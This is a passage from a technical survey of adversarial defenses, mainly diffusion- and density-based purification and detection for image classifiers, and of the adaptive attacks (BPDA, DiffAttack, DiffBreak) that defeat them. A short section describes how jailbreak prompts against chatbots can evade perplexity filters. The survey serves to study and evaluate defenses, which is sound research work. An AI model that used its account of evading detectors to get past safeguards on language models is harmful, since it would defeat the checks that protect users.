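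Zhang and colleagues also replaced the CIFAR-10 diffusion model with one trained on ImageNet and still detected attacks on CIFAR-10 about as well, with AUROC values between 0.966 and 0.999 at a budget of 2/255. This suggests that the detector's success doesn't depend mainly on an accurate density. The detector may instead be responding to a fine-grained pattern that would look out of place in any photograph. An attacker who knows this could try to avoid the pattern.

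Zhang and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255. It maximized the classifier's error minus $\alpha$ times the detector's measure of dissimilarity. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.915, but the share of attacks that fooled the classifier fell from 96% to 4%. They conclude that it is hard to fool the classifier with an image that looks normal enough to evade the detector.

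This evidence is weaker than it seems. The penalty, unlike Carlini and Wagner's, doesn't disappear once the image passes the detector, so at $\alpha = 1$ the attack may give up fooling the classifier to make an already acceptable image look even more normal. The AUROC had already dropped to 0.935 at $\alpha = 0.00001$, where the penalty is so small that the attack probably still fooled the classifier most of the time, but Zhang and colleagues give the success rate only for the two extremes of $\alpha$. Their iterative attacks also take only 5 steps by default, and they don't mention using more for this one.

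The AUROC also doesn't measure how many attacks would get through. With an AUROC of 0.915, a detector could catch anywhere from none to about 92% of the altered images at a 1% false-alarm rate. The paper doesn't report the most useful figure, which would be the share of images that fool the classifier and pass the detector at a fixed threshold.

### Recent tests of adaptive attacks

Researchers still use Zhang and colleagues' detector as a baseline, for example in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026). Two other papers from 2026 tested related detectors against adaptive attackers and reached opposite conclusions.

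*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) studies models that predict future video frames before choosing an action. Its detector measures the size of the denoiser's output at low noise levels, so it is closely related to the score-based detectors. It separated clean from attacked predictions perfectly at the two larger perturbation budgets and with an AUROC of 0.89 at the smallest. When the attacker also minimized the detector's score, the damage to the predictions fell from 0.279 to 0.064 on the paper's scale. The paper concludes that an attacker cannot evade the detector and corrupt the predictions at the same time. One attack does not establish that, as Carlini and Wagner's failed first attempt shows, but the trade-off is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' findings.

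*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) found no such trade-off for detectors that use a classifier's features. The best known of these measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the center of a Gaussian fitted to the features, adjusted for how much the features vary in each direction. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught every attack that wasn't designed to evade it. When the attacker added the distance to the objective, the attack evaded both this detector and a second one fitted to separate data. However, these attacks had the unusual goal of making large changes to an image while keeping the classifier's original label, which may be easier to combine with normal-looking features than a change of label.

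Another approach tests many inputs together. Carlini and Wagner found that a standard statistical test, the maximum mean discrepancy, could not distinguish adversarial from ordinary CIFAR-10 images even with 10,000 of them. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) later showed in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* that the test works if a neural network learns how to compare the images.

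*USAD* (Zhou, Tian et al., 2026) instead measures how widely a batch's features spread and how much they change when noise is added to the images. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test combining both measures detected every batch of ten adversarial images. An adaptive attack lowered the combined test's detection rate to 82%, and that of the spread measure alone from 100% to 19%. With 30 images per batch, the combined test detected every adaptive attack.

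Larger batches help only if enough of the images are adversarial. The combined test flagged every batch of ten adversarial images from an ordinary attack, but only 35% of batches when ten such images were mixed with 40 clean ones. An attacker who needs only one success can therefore hide a single adversarial image among many clean ones. Zhou and colleagues present their test as a complement to detectors that judge single images. They describe Zhang and colleagues' detector as vulnerable to adaptive attacks that target diffusion models, but didn't include it in their comparison.

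### Perplexity filters for text

Language models make the density threshold easy to apply to text, because they compute an exact probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) given the ones before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a perplexity of 20 means that the average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Some automated attacks on chatbots add strings of near-gibberish to a request, which raises its perplexity. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that rejects any request with a higher perplexity than every request in a collection of plainly worded harmful ones. This filter and a version that checked ten tokens at a time both caught every prompt the automated attack had produced. But the filters also flagged about one in ten ordinary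 prompts. When the attacker also optimized for low perplexity, up to 32% of the attacks passed the ten-token version.

A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) notes the same about technical and multilingual text. The filter adds little computation, since the model computes these probabilities anyway. It does not catch attacks written in fluent language. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, although 346 of them were successful attacks.

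## Removing perturbations by moving inputs to higher density

A detector can only refuse to classify a suspicious image. Purification tries to answer anyway, by classifying a more probable image nearby. In PixelDefend, the defense that Song and colleagues built on their PixelCNN, the ideal replacement for an input $x$ is

$$x^* = \arg\max_{z}\; p_\theta(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

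The limit $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ is the most the defense may change each pixel value. If it is at least as large as the attacker's limit, the original image is among the candidates. Song and colleagues set it to 16 steps on CIFAR-10. If an attack changes pixel values by up to 8 steps, the candidates also include images up to 24 steps from the original, and the most probable candidate may be one of those. With a much larger limit, the defense would turn every input into the model's most probable image.

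### One pixel value at a time

Each of the 3,072 values has up to 33 candidates, which makes too many combinations to check. Song and colleagues first tried a standard optimizer that follows the gradient of the log density. They ran it on ten attacked images, from 100 random starting points for each, and most runs made the image less probable. They attribute this to PixelCNN's rugged gradients. Small ripples in the density, like those in the earlier worked example, would have this effect.

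PixelDefend therefore does without slopes. It goes through the image in PixelCNN's own order, row by row, and treats each color value in turn:

1. It takes all values within 16 steps of the received one, cut off at 0 and 255.
2. PixelCNN computes the probability of each value, given the values that PixelDefend has already replaced.
3. PixelDefend keeps the most probable value in the range and moves on.

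This search is greedy, meaning that it never changes a value after choosing it. Suppose one value is $a$ with probability 0.6 and $b$ with probability 0.4. After $a$, the next value is equally likely to be any of ten, but after $b$ only one value is possible. The search picks $a$ and gets a pair with probability 0.06, although a pair with probability 0.4 was available. In Song and colleagues' tests, the purified images were more probable than the attacked ones but still less probable than clean images.

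The ripples that trap a gradient method do not affect this search. It can still fail if PixelCNN assigns too high a likelihood to a wrong image within the 16 steps, and one bad early choice changes the context for every later value.

The paper's headline result is a rise in accuracy from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack at 8 steps per value. The two figures belong to differently trained classifiers:

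| Classifier | Alone | With PixelDefend |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 0% | 46% |
| VGG, ordinary training | 0% | 61% |
| ResNet, trained on one-step attacks | 0% | 69% |
| ResNet, trained on iterative attacks | 32% | not tested |

The 70% comes from a variant of the method in the third row that leaves an image alone if its probability is already high. This raises accuracy on clean images from 88% to 90%. But an adversarial image that is probable enough also passes through unchanged, so an attacker can exploit the variant in the same way as a density detector. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they set the variant's threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks.

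### The 2018 re-evaluation

The attacks in this table targeted only the classifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system by treating the purification steps as extra layers of the network. With so many layers, the gradients vanished, and the attack took ten hours to produce 100 images, all identical to the originals. They took this as evidence that such attacks are hard, but released their code and invited others to try.

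In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner succeeded without differentiating the purifier at all. If $g$ is the purifier and $\ell$ the classifier's loss, then $g(x)$ is close to $x$, so the attacker can pretend that the derivative of $g$ is the identity:

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z\, \ell(z)\,\big|_{z = g(x)}$$

At each step, the attacker purifies the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified version, and uses that gradient to change the unpurified one. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The gradients are slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. The attacker still has to run the real purifier each time. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in place of the real purifier too, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely.

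With a perturbation budget of about 8/255, BPDA reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier behind PixelDefend to 9%, compared with the 46% Song and colleagues had reported. Athalye and colleagues also placed PixelDefend in front of a classifier with strong adversarial training, and found the combination no more robust than the classifier alone, which reached 47%. They did not retest the exact combination behind the 70% figure, but the classifier in that combination had an accuracy of 0% without PixelDefend, so there is little reason to trust that figure either.

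The attack may have succeeded because the greedy search missed the most probable image nearby, or because the search found probable images that the classifier gets wrong. The attack's results fit both explanations, and a better search would fix only the first problem.

Defense-GAN uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a random code $z$ into an image, and replaces each input with the nearest image that $G$ can produce. This treats $G$'s outputs as possible images and everything else as impossible. Athalye and colleagues searched over $z$ for images of handwritten digits that looked like a given original but fooled the classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these images unchanged, since $G$ can produce them exactly. The search always succeeded, though it needed changes about one and a half times as large as those that fool an undefended classifier. So an input can be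 adversarial even if it is possible under the generative model.

The real Defense-GAN resisted this attack because its search for the nearest output is imprecise and moved the images away again. BPDA still reduced its accuracy to 55%. The purifier's error helped the defense here, but defenders should not rely on such errors.

### Adding noise and then removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues replaced the search with a random process in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). Their method, DiffPure, first adds noise to the input until a chosen time $t^*$ between 0 and 1:

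$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha = \exp\left(-\int_0^{t^*} \beta(s)\,ds\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the noise schedule $\beta$ sets how fast the process adds noise. Unlike the simpler process used earlier, this one shrinks the image as it adds noise. Dividing by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ undoes the shrinking and leaves $x + \sigma\varepsilon$, with $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

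A diffusion model then runs its random sampler from $t^*$ back to 0, using the learned score at each noise level, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues use time steps of 0.001, so $t^* = 0.1$ takes 100 steps.

Their argument for the first stage is that noise washes out the difference between clean and attacked images. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the distributions of clean and attacked images after noise has been accumulating until time $t$, then

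$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) = -\frac{\beta(t)}{2}\int p_t(x)\,\|\nabla \log p_t(x) - \nabla \log q_t(x)\|^2\,dx \le 0$$

The divergence therefore keeps shrinking until the two distributions are equal. This result is correct, but it isn't enough to show that the defense works. The same inequality holds for any two distributions, including pictures of cats and pictures of dogs, so noise also gradually removes the differences between classes. Nor does the inequality determine how close the distributions are at the $t^*$ that the defender uses.

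The second stage has a more informative description, which Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, derive from Bayes' theorem. Let $u = x + \sigma\varepsilon$ be the noisy input after rescaling. If the score is exact, the sampler produces an output $z$ with density

$$p(z \mid u) \propto p(z)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\|z-u\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The weight of each possible output $z$ is its density $p(z)$ times its closeness to the noisy input. The noise level $\sigma$ sets how quickly closeness falls off with distance. With a learned score, the model's density replaces $p(z)$, so the model's errors affect the weights. Xiao and colleagues start the sampler from the input itself, run it several times with different random seeds, classify each output, and take the majority label.

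### Ten standard deviations

Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.1 for attacks on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget. In the standard settings for this kind of diffusion model, $\beta$ rises linearly from 0.1 to 20 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The integral of $\beta$ up to 0.1 is then $0.01 + 0.0995 = 0.1095$, which gives $\alpha \approx 0.896$ and $\sigma \approx 0.34$. On the 0 to 255 scale, this noise is about 43 steps per pixel value.

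The perturbation remains detectable under the noise, even though the attacker changes each value by at most 8 steps. As with the weaker noise considered earlier, only the noise along the perturbation's own direction matters. An attacker who uses the full 8 steps on all 3,072 values moves the image $8\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 443$ steps along that direction, where the noise has a standard deviation of only 43. The perturbation therefore shifts the noisy image by about ten standard deviations. Someone who knew the original image and the perturbation could tell from the noisy image whether the perturbation was present, and would be wrong about once in six million tries.

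The noise alone does not hide the attack, then, and the denoiser has to remove it. The denoiser doesn't know the original image or the direction of the perturbation. It can only rely on what photographs usually look like. Suppose that, along the direction of the attack, photographs follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. By the formula for $p(z \mid u)$, the average output keeps this share of the shift:

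$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If the perturbation is a fine-grained pattern along which photographs vary by only 10 steps, about 5% of it survives, and the shift falls from 443 steps to 22. Purification is designed for this case. If the model's estimate of $s$ in that direction were 43 instead of 10, half of the perturbation would remain.

At the other extreme, the attacker could brighten every value by 8 steps. If the average brightness of photographs varies by 30 steps, then $s$ is about 1,660 along this direction, and even a perfect denoiser would keep more than 99.9% of the change. Brightening is usually harmless, but an attacker can look for other directions in which photographs vary a lot and the classifier is easy to fool. Nie and colleagues mention a related weakness in DiffPure, which cannot defend against corruptions of an image's colors.

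Under a standard set of attacks, with gradients computed through the whole process, DiffPure kept a robust accuracy of 70.6%. Nie and colleagues then changed how the diffusion model gets from a noisy image to a clean one:

| Method | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampler (DiffPure) | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| Probability-flow equation | 90.8% | 39.9% |
| Random steps using only the score for clean images | 87.4% | 38.5% |

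All three methods use the same diffusion model, so its accuracy cannot explain the difference. Nie and colleagues suggest that the probability flow is too predictable and that the last method does not use what the model has learned about noisy images. Randomness may also have mainly made the attack harder to carry out. This probably explains some of the gap, since *ADBM* (2024) later used a better attack to lower DiffPure's robust accuracy from a reported 71.3% to 45.8%.

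### Climbing the density

A diffusion model can also serve as a guide for climbing straight uphill. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, start at the input and repeatedly take a step along the learned score:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + a_k\, s_\theta(x_k)$$

The step size $a_k$ adapts to how quickly the score changes nearby, and the process stops when the score is almost zero. Earlier methods used models trained for likelihood and needed more than 1,000 random steps. Yoon and colleagues chose score matching because it directly trains the gradient that purification uses.

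A spurious maximum would break this method most directly, since the climb toward higher density stops wherever the score is zero. An attacker beats the defense by finding such a maximum near the original image, at a point the classifier gets wrong. A wrong slope is nearly as bad, because each step starts where the previous one ended and errors can accumulate.

Yoon and colleagues tried an attack of this kind, which combines the direction that fools the classifier with the direction of the score. It was no more effective than BPDA. However, it gives the signs of the two directions equal weight, so it changes a pixel only when the signs agree. This makes it a weaker test than an attack that raises the density only as far as necessary.

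Without added noise, the method's accuracy was 76.9% under BPDA but only 47.6% under an attack that queries the model without using gradients. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign, because an attacker who can use gradients has more information and should do better. It usually means that the attack is relying on misleading gradients.

Yoon and colleagues therefore add noise before the climb and average the classifier's outputs over ten runs. Accuracy rose to 80.8% under the query attack and was 70.0% under BPDA, while accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.1%. They explain that the noise screens out the relatively small perturbation. But the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 steps, and a perturbation that uses the full budget still shifts the image by seven of these standard deviations. The noise more plausibly helps by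 moving the image out of narrow spurious maxima and into the kind of noisy region where the network was trained.

Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, use the denoiser differently. Their method, ScoreOpt, adjusts the image until the denoiser can restore it well from noise. In its basic form it minimizes

$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}(x + \sqrt{t}\,\varepsilon,\, t) - x\|^2$$

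averaged over random noise and a range of low noise levels $t$. This is the squared error from the ELBO formula, without the weights that would make it a bound on the log-likelihood.

Running the basic form for too many steps considerably lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images, because the images drifted toward the peaks of the density and lost their content. Karczewski and colleagues' blank and cartoon-like images show what moving toward these peaks can produce. A more accurate density estimate would not necessarily help, since simple images probably do have a higher density than detailed ones.

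ScoreOpt needs something to hold the image in place. Zhang, Luo and Zhang first added a penalty on the distance to the received image, $\lambda\|x - x_a\|^2$, where $x_a$ is the attacked input. This preserved accuracy on clean images but also preserved much of the attack, and the results depended heavily on $\lambda$. Their final version compares the denoised forms of the two images instead:

$$\|\hat{x}(x + \sqrt{t}\,\varepsilon_1,\, t) - \hat{x}(x_a + \sqrt{t}\,\varepsilon_2,\, t)\|^2$$

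The penalty holds the image near the denoised form of $x_a$, so the method removes what the denoiser removes and keeps the rest. Accuracy then levels off instead of declining as the number of steps grows. The weakness is that the denoiser both guides the image and determines the point it is held to. If the denoiser's slopes are wrong along the attack's direction, part of the perturbation survives in the denoised form of $x_a$, and the penalty keeps it in the image. ScoreOpt's robust accuracy was 90.6% under BPDA but 67.7% under an attack that approximated the purifier's gradient.

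*NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes likelihood maximization, which it credits to Chen and others. This method changes the image to increase its ELBO, a lower bound on the model's log-likelihood. Because the gap between the two varies from image to image, the search can end at a spurious maximum, where the denoiser handles the image well but the model's density has no peak. Hoang and colleagues also minimize an expected reconstruction error, but they look for broad minima rather than sharp ones.

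Climbing even an exact density can move an input to the wrong class. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, point out that a density without labels can peak at the boundary between two classes. For example, if two equally common classes have inputs that follow bell curves of variance 1, centered at −0.9 and 0.9, their combined density has a single peak at 0, which is the boundary. Climbing this density moves every input to the boundary, where any small error determines the label.

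Their remedy, COUP, adds a term to the climb that raises the classifier's confidence in its current answer:

$$\log p_\theta(x) + \lambda \log \max_y\, \hat{p}(y \mid x)$$

where $\hat{p}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$. This keeps clean images away from the boundary. But on an adversarial example the current answer is wrong, so the extra term pushes the image further into the wrong class until the density term has corrected the label. COUP still reached a robust accuracy of 73.1% on the attacks that DiffPure had faced, a gain of two or three points.

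All these methods also need a sensible measure of closeness. A slight blur or distortion can leave a picture easy to recognize and still change many pixel values by a lot, so the original may not count as close. Nan and colleagues therefore estimate the image and the change together. They search for the most probable combination of a clean image $x$ and settings $\eta$ for the change, such as the shape of a blur:

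$$\max_{x,\,\eta}\; \log p(x) + \log p(\eta) + \log p(x_a \mid x, \eta)$$

On traffic signs that an attacker had blurred, distorted or partly covered, this raised average robust accuracy from 43.2% with ordinary purification to 70.8%. However, the defender has to know the type of change in advance, so the defense depends more on the particular attack than ordinary purification does.

### Choosing the noise level

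Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation, but also more of the picture. When Nie and colleagues increased $t^*$, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy on attacked images first rose and then fell. Raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 increases the noise from about 33 to 43 steps per value. This change raised robust accuracy under BPDA from 77.4% to 81.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%.

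The best setting also depends on the task. On photographs of faces, where the classifier only had to detect eyeglasses, Nie and colleagues could raise $t^*$ to 0.5, and the classifier still labeled 93.8% of clean images correctly. Glasses are probably coarse enough for the denoiser to recover from much stronger noise.

Nie and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the purified image can be from the original. With high probability, the distance is at most

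$$\|\delta\| + \sigma C + \gamma C_s$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $C$ is slightly more than $\sqrt{2D}$, $\gamma$ is half the integral of $\beta$ up to $t^*$, and $C_s$ depends on the largest score. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, which is why too much noise is harmful. But the limit is far too loose to guarantee a correct label. In the CIFAR-10 example, the middle term alone is nearly eight times the length of a perturbation that uses the whole budget. The limit is also lowest when $t^*$ is zero and the defense does nothing, so it cannot explain why purification helps.

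Xiao and colleagues' formula shows another effect of the noise level, which is how much an error in the density matters. For their analysis, they consider a purifier that always returns the output with the greatest weight. Let $x_0$ be the original image and $z$ an image of another class, at a distance $d$ from it. If the attacker moves the input a distance $m$ from $x_0$ straight toward $z$, the purifier prefers $x_0$ as long as

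$$m < \frac{d}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{d}\,\log\frac{p(x_0)}{p(z)}$$

If the two images are equally probable, the purifier picks the nearer one. Suppose they differ by 18 steps in every pixel value. The halfway point is at 9 steps, so an attack of 8 steps fails. But with noise of 43 steps, the attack succeeds if the model overestimates the log-probability of $z$ relative to $x_0$ by about 30 nats, or 0.014 bits per dimension. With noise of 10 steps, the overestimate would have to be about 550 nats for the attack to succeed.

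The attack succeeds just as well if $z$ really is more probable by that amount, perhaps because it is a simpler picture. DiffPure samples its output instead of always taking the best one, so the number of similar images also matters, and a single very probable picture has less influence. Stronger noise can also help the defender. If the attacker could move the image 10 of the 18 steps, a true advantage of about 30 nats for the original would be enough to save it with noise of 43 steps but not 10.

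## How purification fares when the attacker targets the generative model

In 2022 Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, let a classifier label about 71% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Later evaluations of the same defense, with the same perturbation limit of 8/255, found about 46%, or less than 20% under a stricter way of counting. The figures fell because attackers computed better gradients and some of them no longer assumed they would get only one try.

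### From 71% to 46%

Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found projected gradient descent (PGD), the basic iterative attack, more effective than AutoAttack. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) added a term to the attacker's objective that disturbs the purification at intermediate noise levels. *ADBM* returned to plain PGD, with 200 steps and full gradients. In *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) used AutoAttack with gradient code that corrects errors in earlier software.

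The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy at 8/255 when each attacked image gets one random purification. The two classifiers are a smaller and a larger version of the same network.

| Evaluation | Attack | Images | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, approximate gradients | 512 | 70.6% | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, gradients of a shortened purifier | 512 | 46.8% | 51.1% |
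| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack, full gradients | probably 128 | 46.9% | 45.3% |
| *ADBM* | PGD, full gradients | 512 | – | 45.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected full gradients | 256 | 48.0% | – |

The sample size for DiffAttack is inferred from its twelve CIFAR-10 accuracies, which are all multiples of 1/128. The ADBM figure is in the last column because the paper compares it with earlier results for the larger classifier.

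The figures 71%, 51%, 47% and 46% mix results from the two classifiers, so they don't show a steady decline. For the smaller classifier, Lee and Kim had already reached 46.8% in 2023, and none of the later attacks in the table did better. Sampling error is about two percentage points with 512 images and four with 128, so most of the later differences are too small to interpret. *ADBM* found that doubling the attack steps, or the purifications per step, made no real difference. About 46% therefore seems a fair estimate against an attacker with a single try.

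That is lower than the 53% average for the adversarially trained models mentioned earlier. The two defenses don't combine well either. When Lee and Kim put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, accuracy under attack fell from 69.0% to 58.2%.

DiffPure's robustness also fell in other settings. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, DiffAttack lowered the smaller classifier's accuracy from 78.6% to 64.1%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it lowered a common classifier's accuracy from 40.9% to 28.1%.

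### Gradients through a hundred denoising steps

An attacker who wants DiffPure's exact gradient has to differentiate through all 100 denoising steps, and software that stores every intermediate result runs out of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which avoids this storage by solving a second equation to compute the gradient. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

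Lee and Kim instead computed gradients for a shortened purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps and is small enough to differentiate directly. They then tested the attacked images on the full purifier. With PGD and the smaller classifier, this attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8%, compared with 74.4% for an attack using adjoint gradients, which are inaccurate derivatives of the full purifier.

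BPDA, the approximation that broke PixelDefend, is weaker still and left DiffPure with 81.5%. Lee and Kim found similar gaps for other purifiers:

| Defense | BPDA | Gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues' score-based method | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP, which steers DiffPure's output toward the input | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO, a denoiser without a diffusion model | 47.2% | 0.0% |

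BPDA can also hide large differences between versions of a defense. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without steering and with two kinds of steering, and accuracy under BPDA was about 75% for all three. When the attack used gradients through the purifier, accuracy was 38.4% without steering and 6.9% with the kind of steering that best preserved clean images.

Checkpointing lets the attacker compute the full gradient with limited memory by saving the image after every denoising step and later recomputing the steps one at a time, in reverse order. Kassis and colleagues found several errors in earlier implementations. One error is that the code that recomputes the steps rounds the time variable differently from the solver, so the network runs at slightly different noise levels. On a test image at DiffPure's usual setting, this made the error in the gradient as large as the gradient itself.

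Another error affects purifiers that use the input image to steer the output. Earlier attacks ignored this steering, which gives the input a second way to influence the result. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise, so the input influences the result only through steering. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 92.7%. After restoring the missing gradients, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.8% when the defense took a majority vote over 128 purifications, and 2.7% when a single wrong answer among them counted as a success for the attacker.

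For DiffPure with one purification, the corrections made less difference. Kassis and colleagues' 48.0% is no lower than the results of Lee and Kim or Kang and colleagues, although their attack used only 10 steps. Liu and colleagues, also using full gradients, reported a much higher 62.1% in 2025, so implementation quality can still change the result considerably.

Because purification is random, attackers also purify the image several times at each step and average the gradients. Kassis and colleagues found that the average became steadier up to about 64 purifications, while most earlier attacks had used 10 to 20. But in *ADBM*'s test, going from 20 purifications to 40 lowered DiffPure's accuracy only from 45.8% to 45.6%, so using too few is unlikely to explain much of the remaining accuracy.

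### When the attacker can try again

Suppose the classifier mislabels 30% of the purified versions of an attacked image. A test with one purification will count the image as robust 70% of the time. An attacker who can submit the image ten times will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%.

Wang, Fu and colleagues published the DiffHammer attack in 2024 with a stricter measure, which counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels all ten purifications correctly at every step of the attack. By this measure, DiffPure's accuracy was 36.9% under an ordinary gradient attack and 22.7% under DiffHammer, which is designed to ignore misleading gradients from purification paths that are hard to attack.

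Kassis and colleagues then repeated these attacks with their own gradient code. They used the larger classifier, 256 images, a budget of 8/255 and up to 100 steps:

| Attack | All ten purifications correct | Majority of ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% |

The paper's headline claim that robustness drops "below 17.19%" refers to the first column. Better gradients may not explain the whole drop from the earlier 36.9%, because that figure was measured with PGD and the new one with AutoAttack.

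Purifying an image once reveals little about that particular image, but the average over many images is an unbiased estimate of accuracy against an attacker with one try. Kassis and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the single-purification test statistically invalid. The test's relevance depends on how many tries an attacker gets. A login system might block someone after ten, but a spammer can often resubmit without limit.

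The stricter measure can count chance errors as successful attacks, because ten purifications at each of 100 steps give the attacker up to 1,000 chances to get a wrong label. If purification caused an unaltered image to be misclassified 0.1% of the time, 63% of unaltered images would fail at least once in 1,000 tries. Kassis and colleagues measure clean accuracy with one purification, so their results don't show how many unaltered images would pass the same test. Chance is probably not the main cause of the low robust accuracy, however. With 128 purifications per step, robust accuracy was 17.58%, and an attack that relied on chance should have lowered it further with so many more tries.

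They propose purifying each image several times and using the most common label. Voting over 128 purifications raised DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 48%, even though the attacker also averaged gradients over that many. Clean accuracy was 92%. Purifying an image 128 times took 26.5 seconds on a data-center graphics card, compared with 5.3 seconds for purifying it once.

### Smooth perturbations

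The vote helped against attacks that change pixels individually, which produces fine-grained patterns. Kassis and colleagues also searched for changes that vary gradually between neighboring pixels. Noise hides these changes less well, and they need not make an image less probable. They reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 with 128 votes and to 0% on ImageNet with eight votes. When Kassis and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.8%.

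These figures are not directly comparable with the 48% above, because a learned measure of visual similarity, not the 8/255 bound, limits the smooth changes. The images still look much like the originals, so the result is a serious problem for any defense meant to work without knowing the type of attack in advance.

### What DiffBreak's theorem proves

Defenders of DiffPure argue that its outputs follow the distribution of natural images, where the classifier is reliable. Kassis and colleagues reply with a theorem that a gradient attack on the whole system steers the learned score, so that the purifier itself produces adversarial images.

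Let $f(z)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label for a purified image $z$, and let $p_\theta(z \mid x)$ be the distribution of purified images for the input $x$. With the random noise $\omega$ written out, the purified image is $P(x,\omega)$. The attacker wants to lower the average of $f$, and the proof writes the gradient of that average in two ways:

$$\int f(z)\,\nabla_x\, p_\theta(z \mid x)\,dz \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\nabla_x f(P(x,\omega))\right]$$

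On the left-hand side, the classifier's outputs are fixed weights, and the attacker changes only how often each purified image occurs. In practice, an attacker computes the right-hand side by averaging gradients over many random purifications.

The equation is correct, but it would hold for any smooth random preprocessing, even a purifier whose learned score matched the true score exactly, because the proof never uses the difference between the two. The theorem describes the attack as modifying the network's parameters, but the attack changes only the network's input. The equation also doesn't show that the attack targets the diffusion model "rather than the classifier", since the gradient on the right-hand side passes through both.

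The conclusion that the outputs need not follow the natural distribution is still true, for a simpler reason. They follow it only on average over random natural inputs. For any single input, even a perfect sampler favors outputs close to it, so an attacker who moves the input also moves the outputs. With a perfect score, the outputs would still be natural images, though perhaps of the wrong class. An imperfect score could also produce unnatural images. Repeating the attack on artificial data with a known density would show how much each problem contributes, but Kassis and colleagues did not try this.

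Kang and colleagues have a theorem that does mention score errors. It compares the attacked image at a given noise level while DiffPure is adding noise with the image at the same level while it is removing noise. The total variation distance between these two distributions is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\text{score error} + C_1} + \sqrt{2 - 2e^{-C_2\|\delta\|^2}} + \epsilon_{\text{re}}$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\epsilon_{\text{re}}$ covers the reconstruction error on clean images, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the noise. They conclude that driving the two distributions apart forces the score to be inaccurate. But in DiffPure's usual CIFAR-10 setting, $C_2$ is at least 1.2, and a perturbation that uses the whole 8/255 budget has a squared length of about 12 on the model's pixel scale. The middle term alone is then about 1.41. A total variation distance can never exceed 1, so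 the inequality holds however small the score error is, and the conclusion does not follow.

The experiments don't settle the matter either. DiffAttack's extra term, meant to cause score errors, gave no advantage over the plain attack in the majority vote on CIFAR-10 and did worse on ImageNet. Kassis and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary gradients already steer the score well enough, but the result would look the same if score errors were only a small part of the problem.

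### Density or randomness

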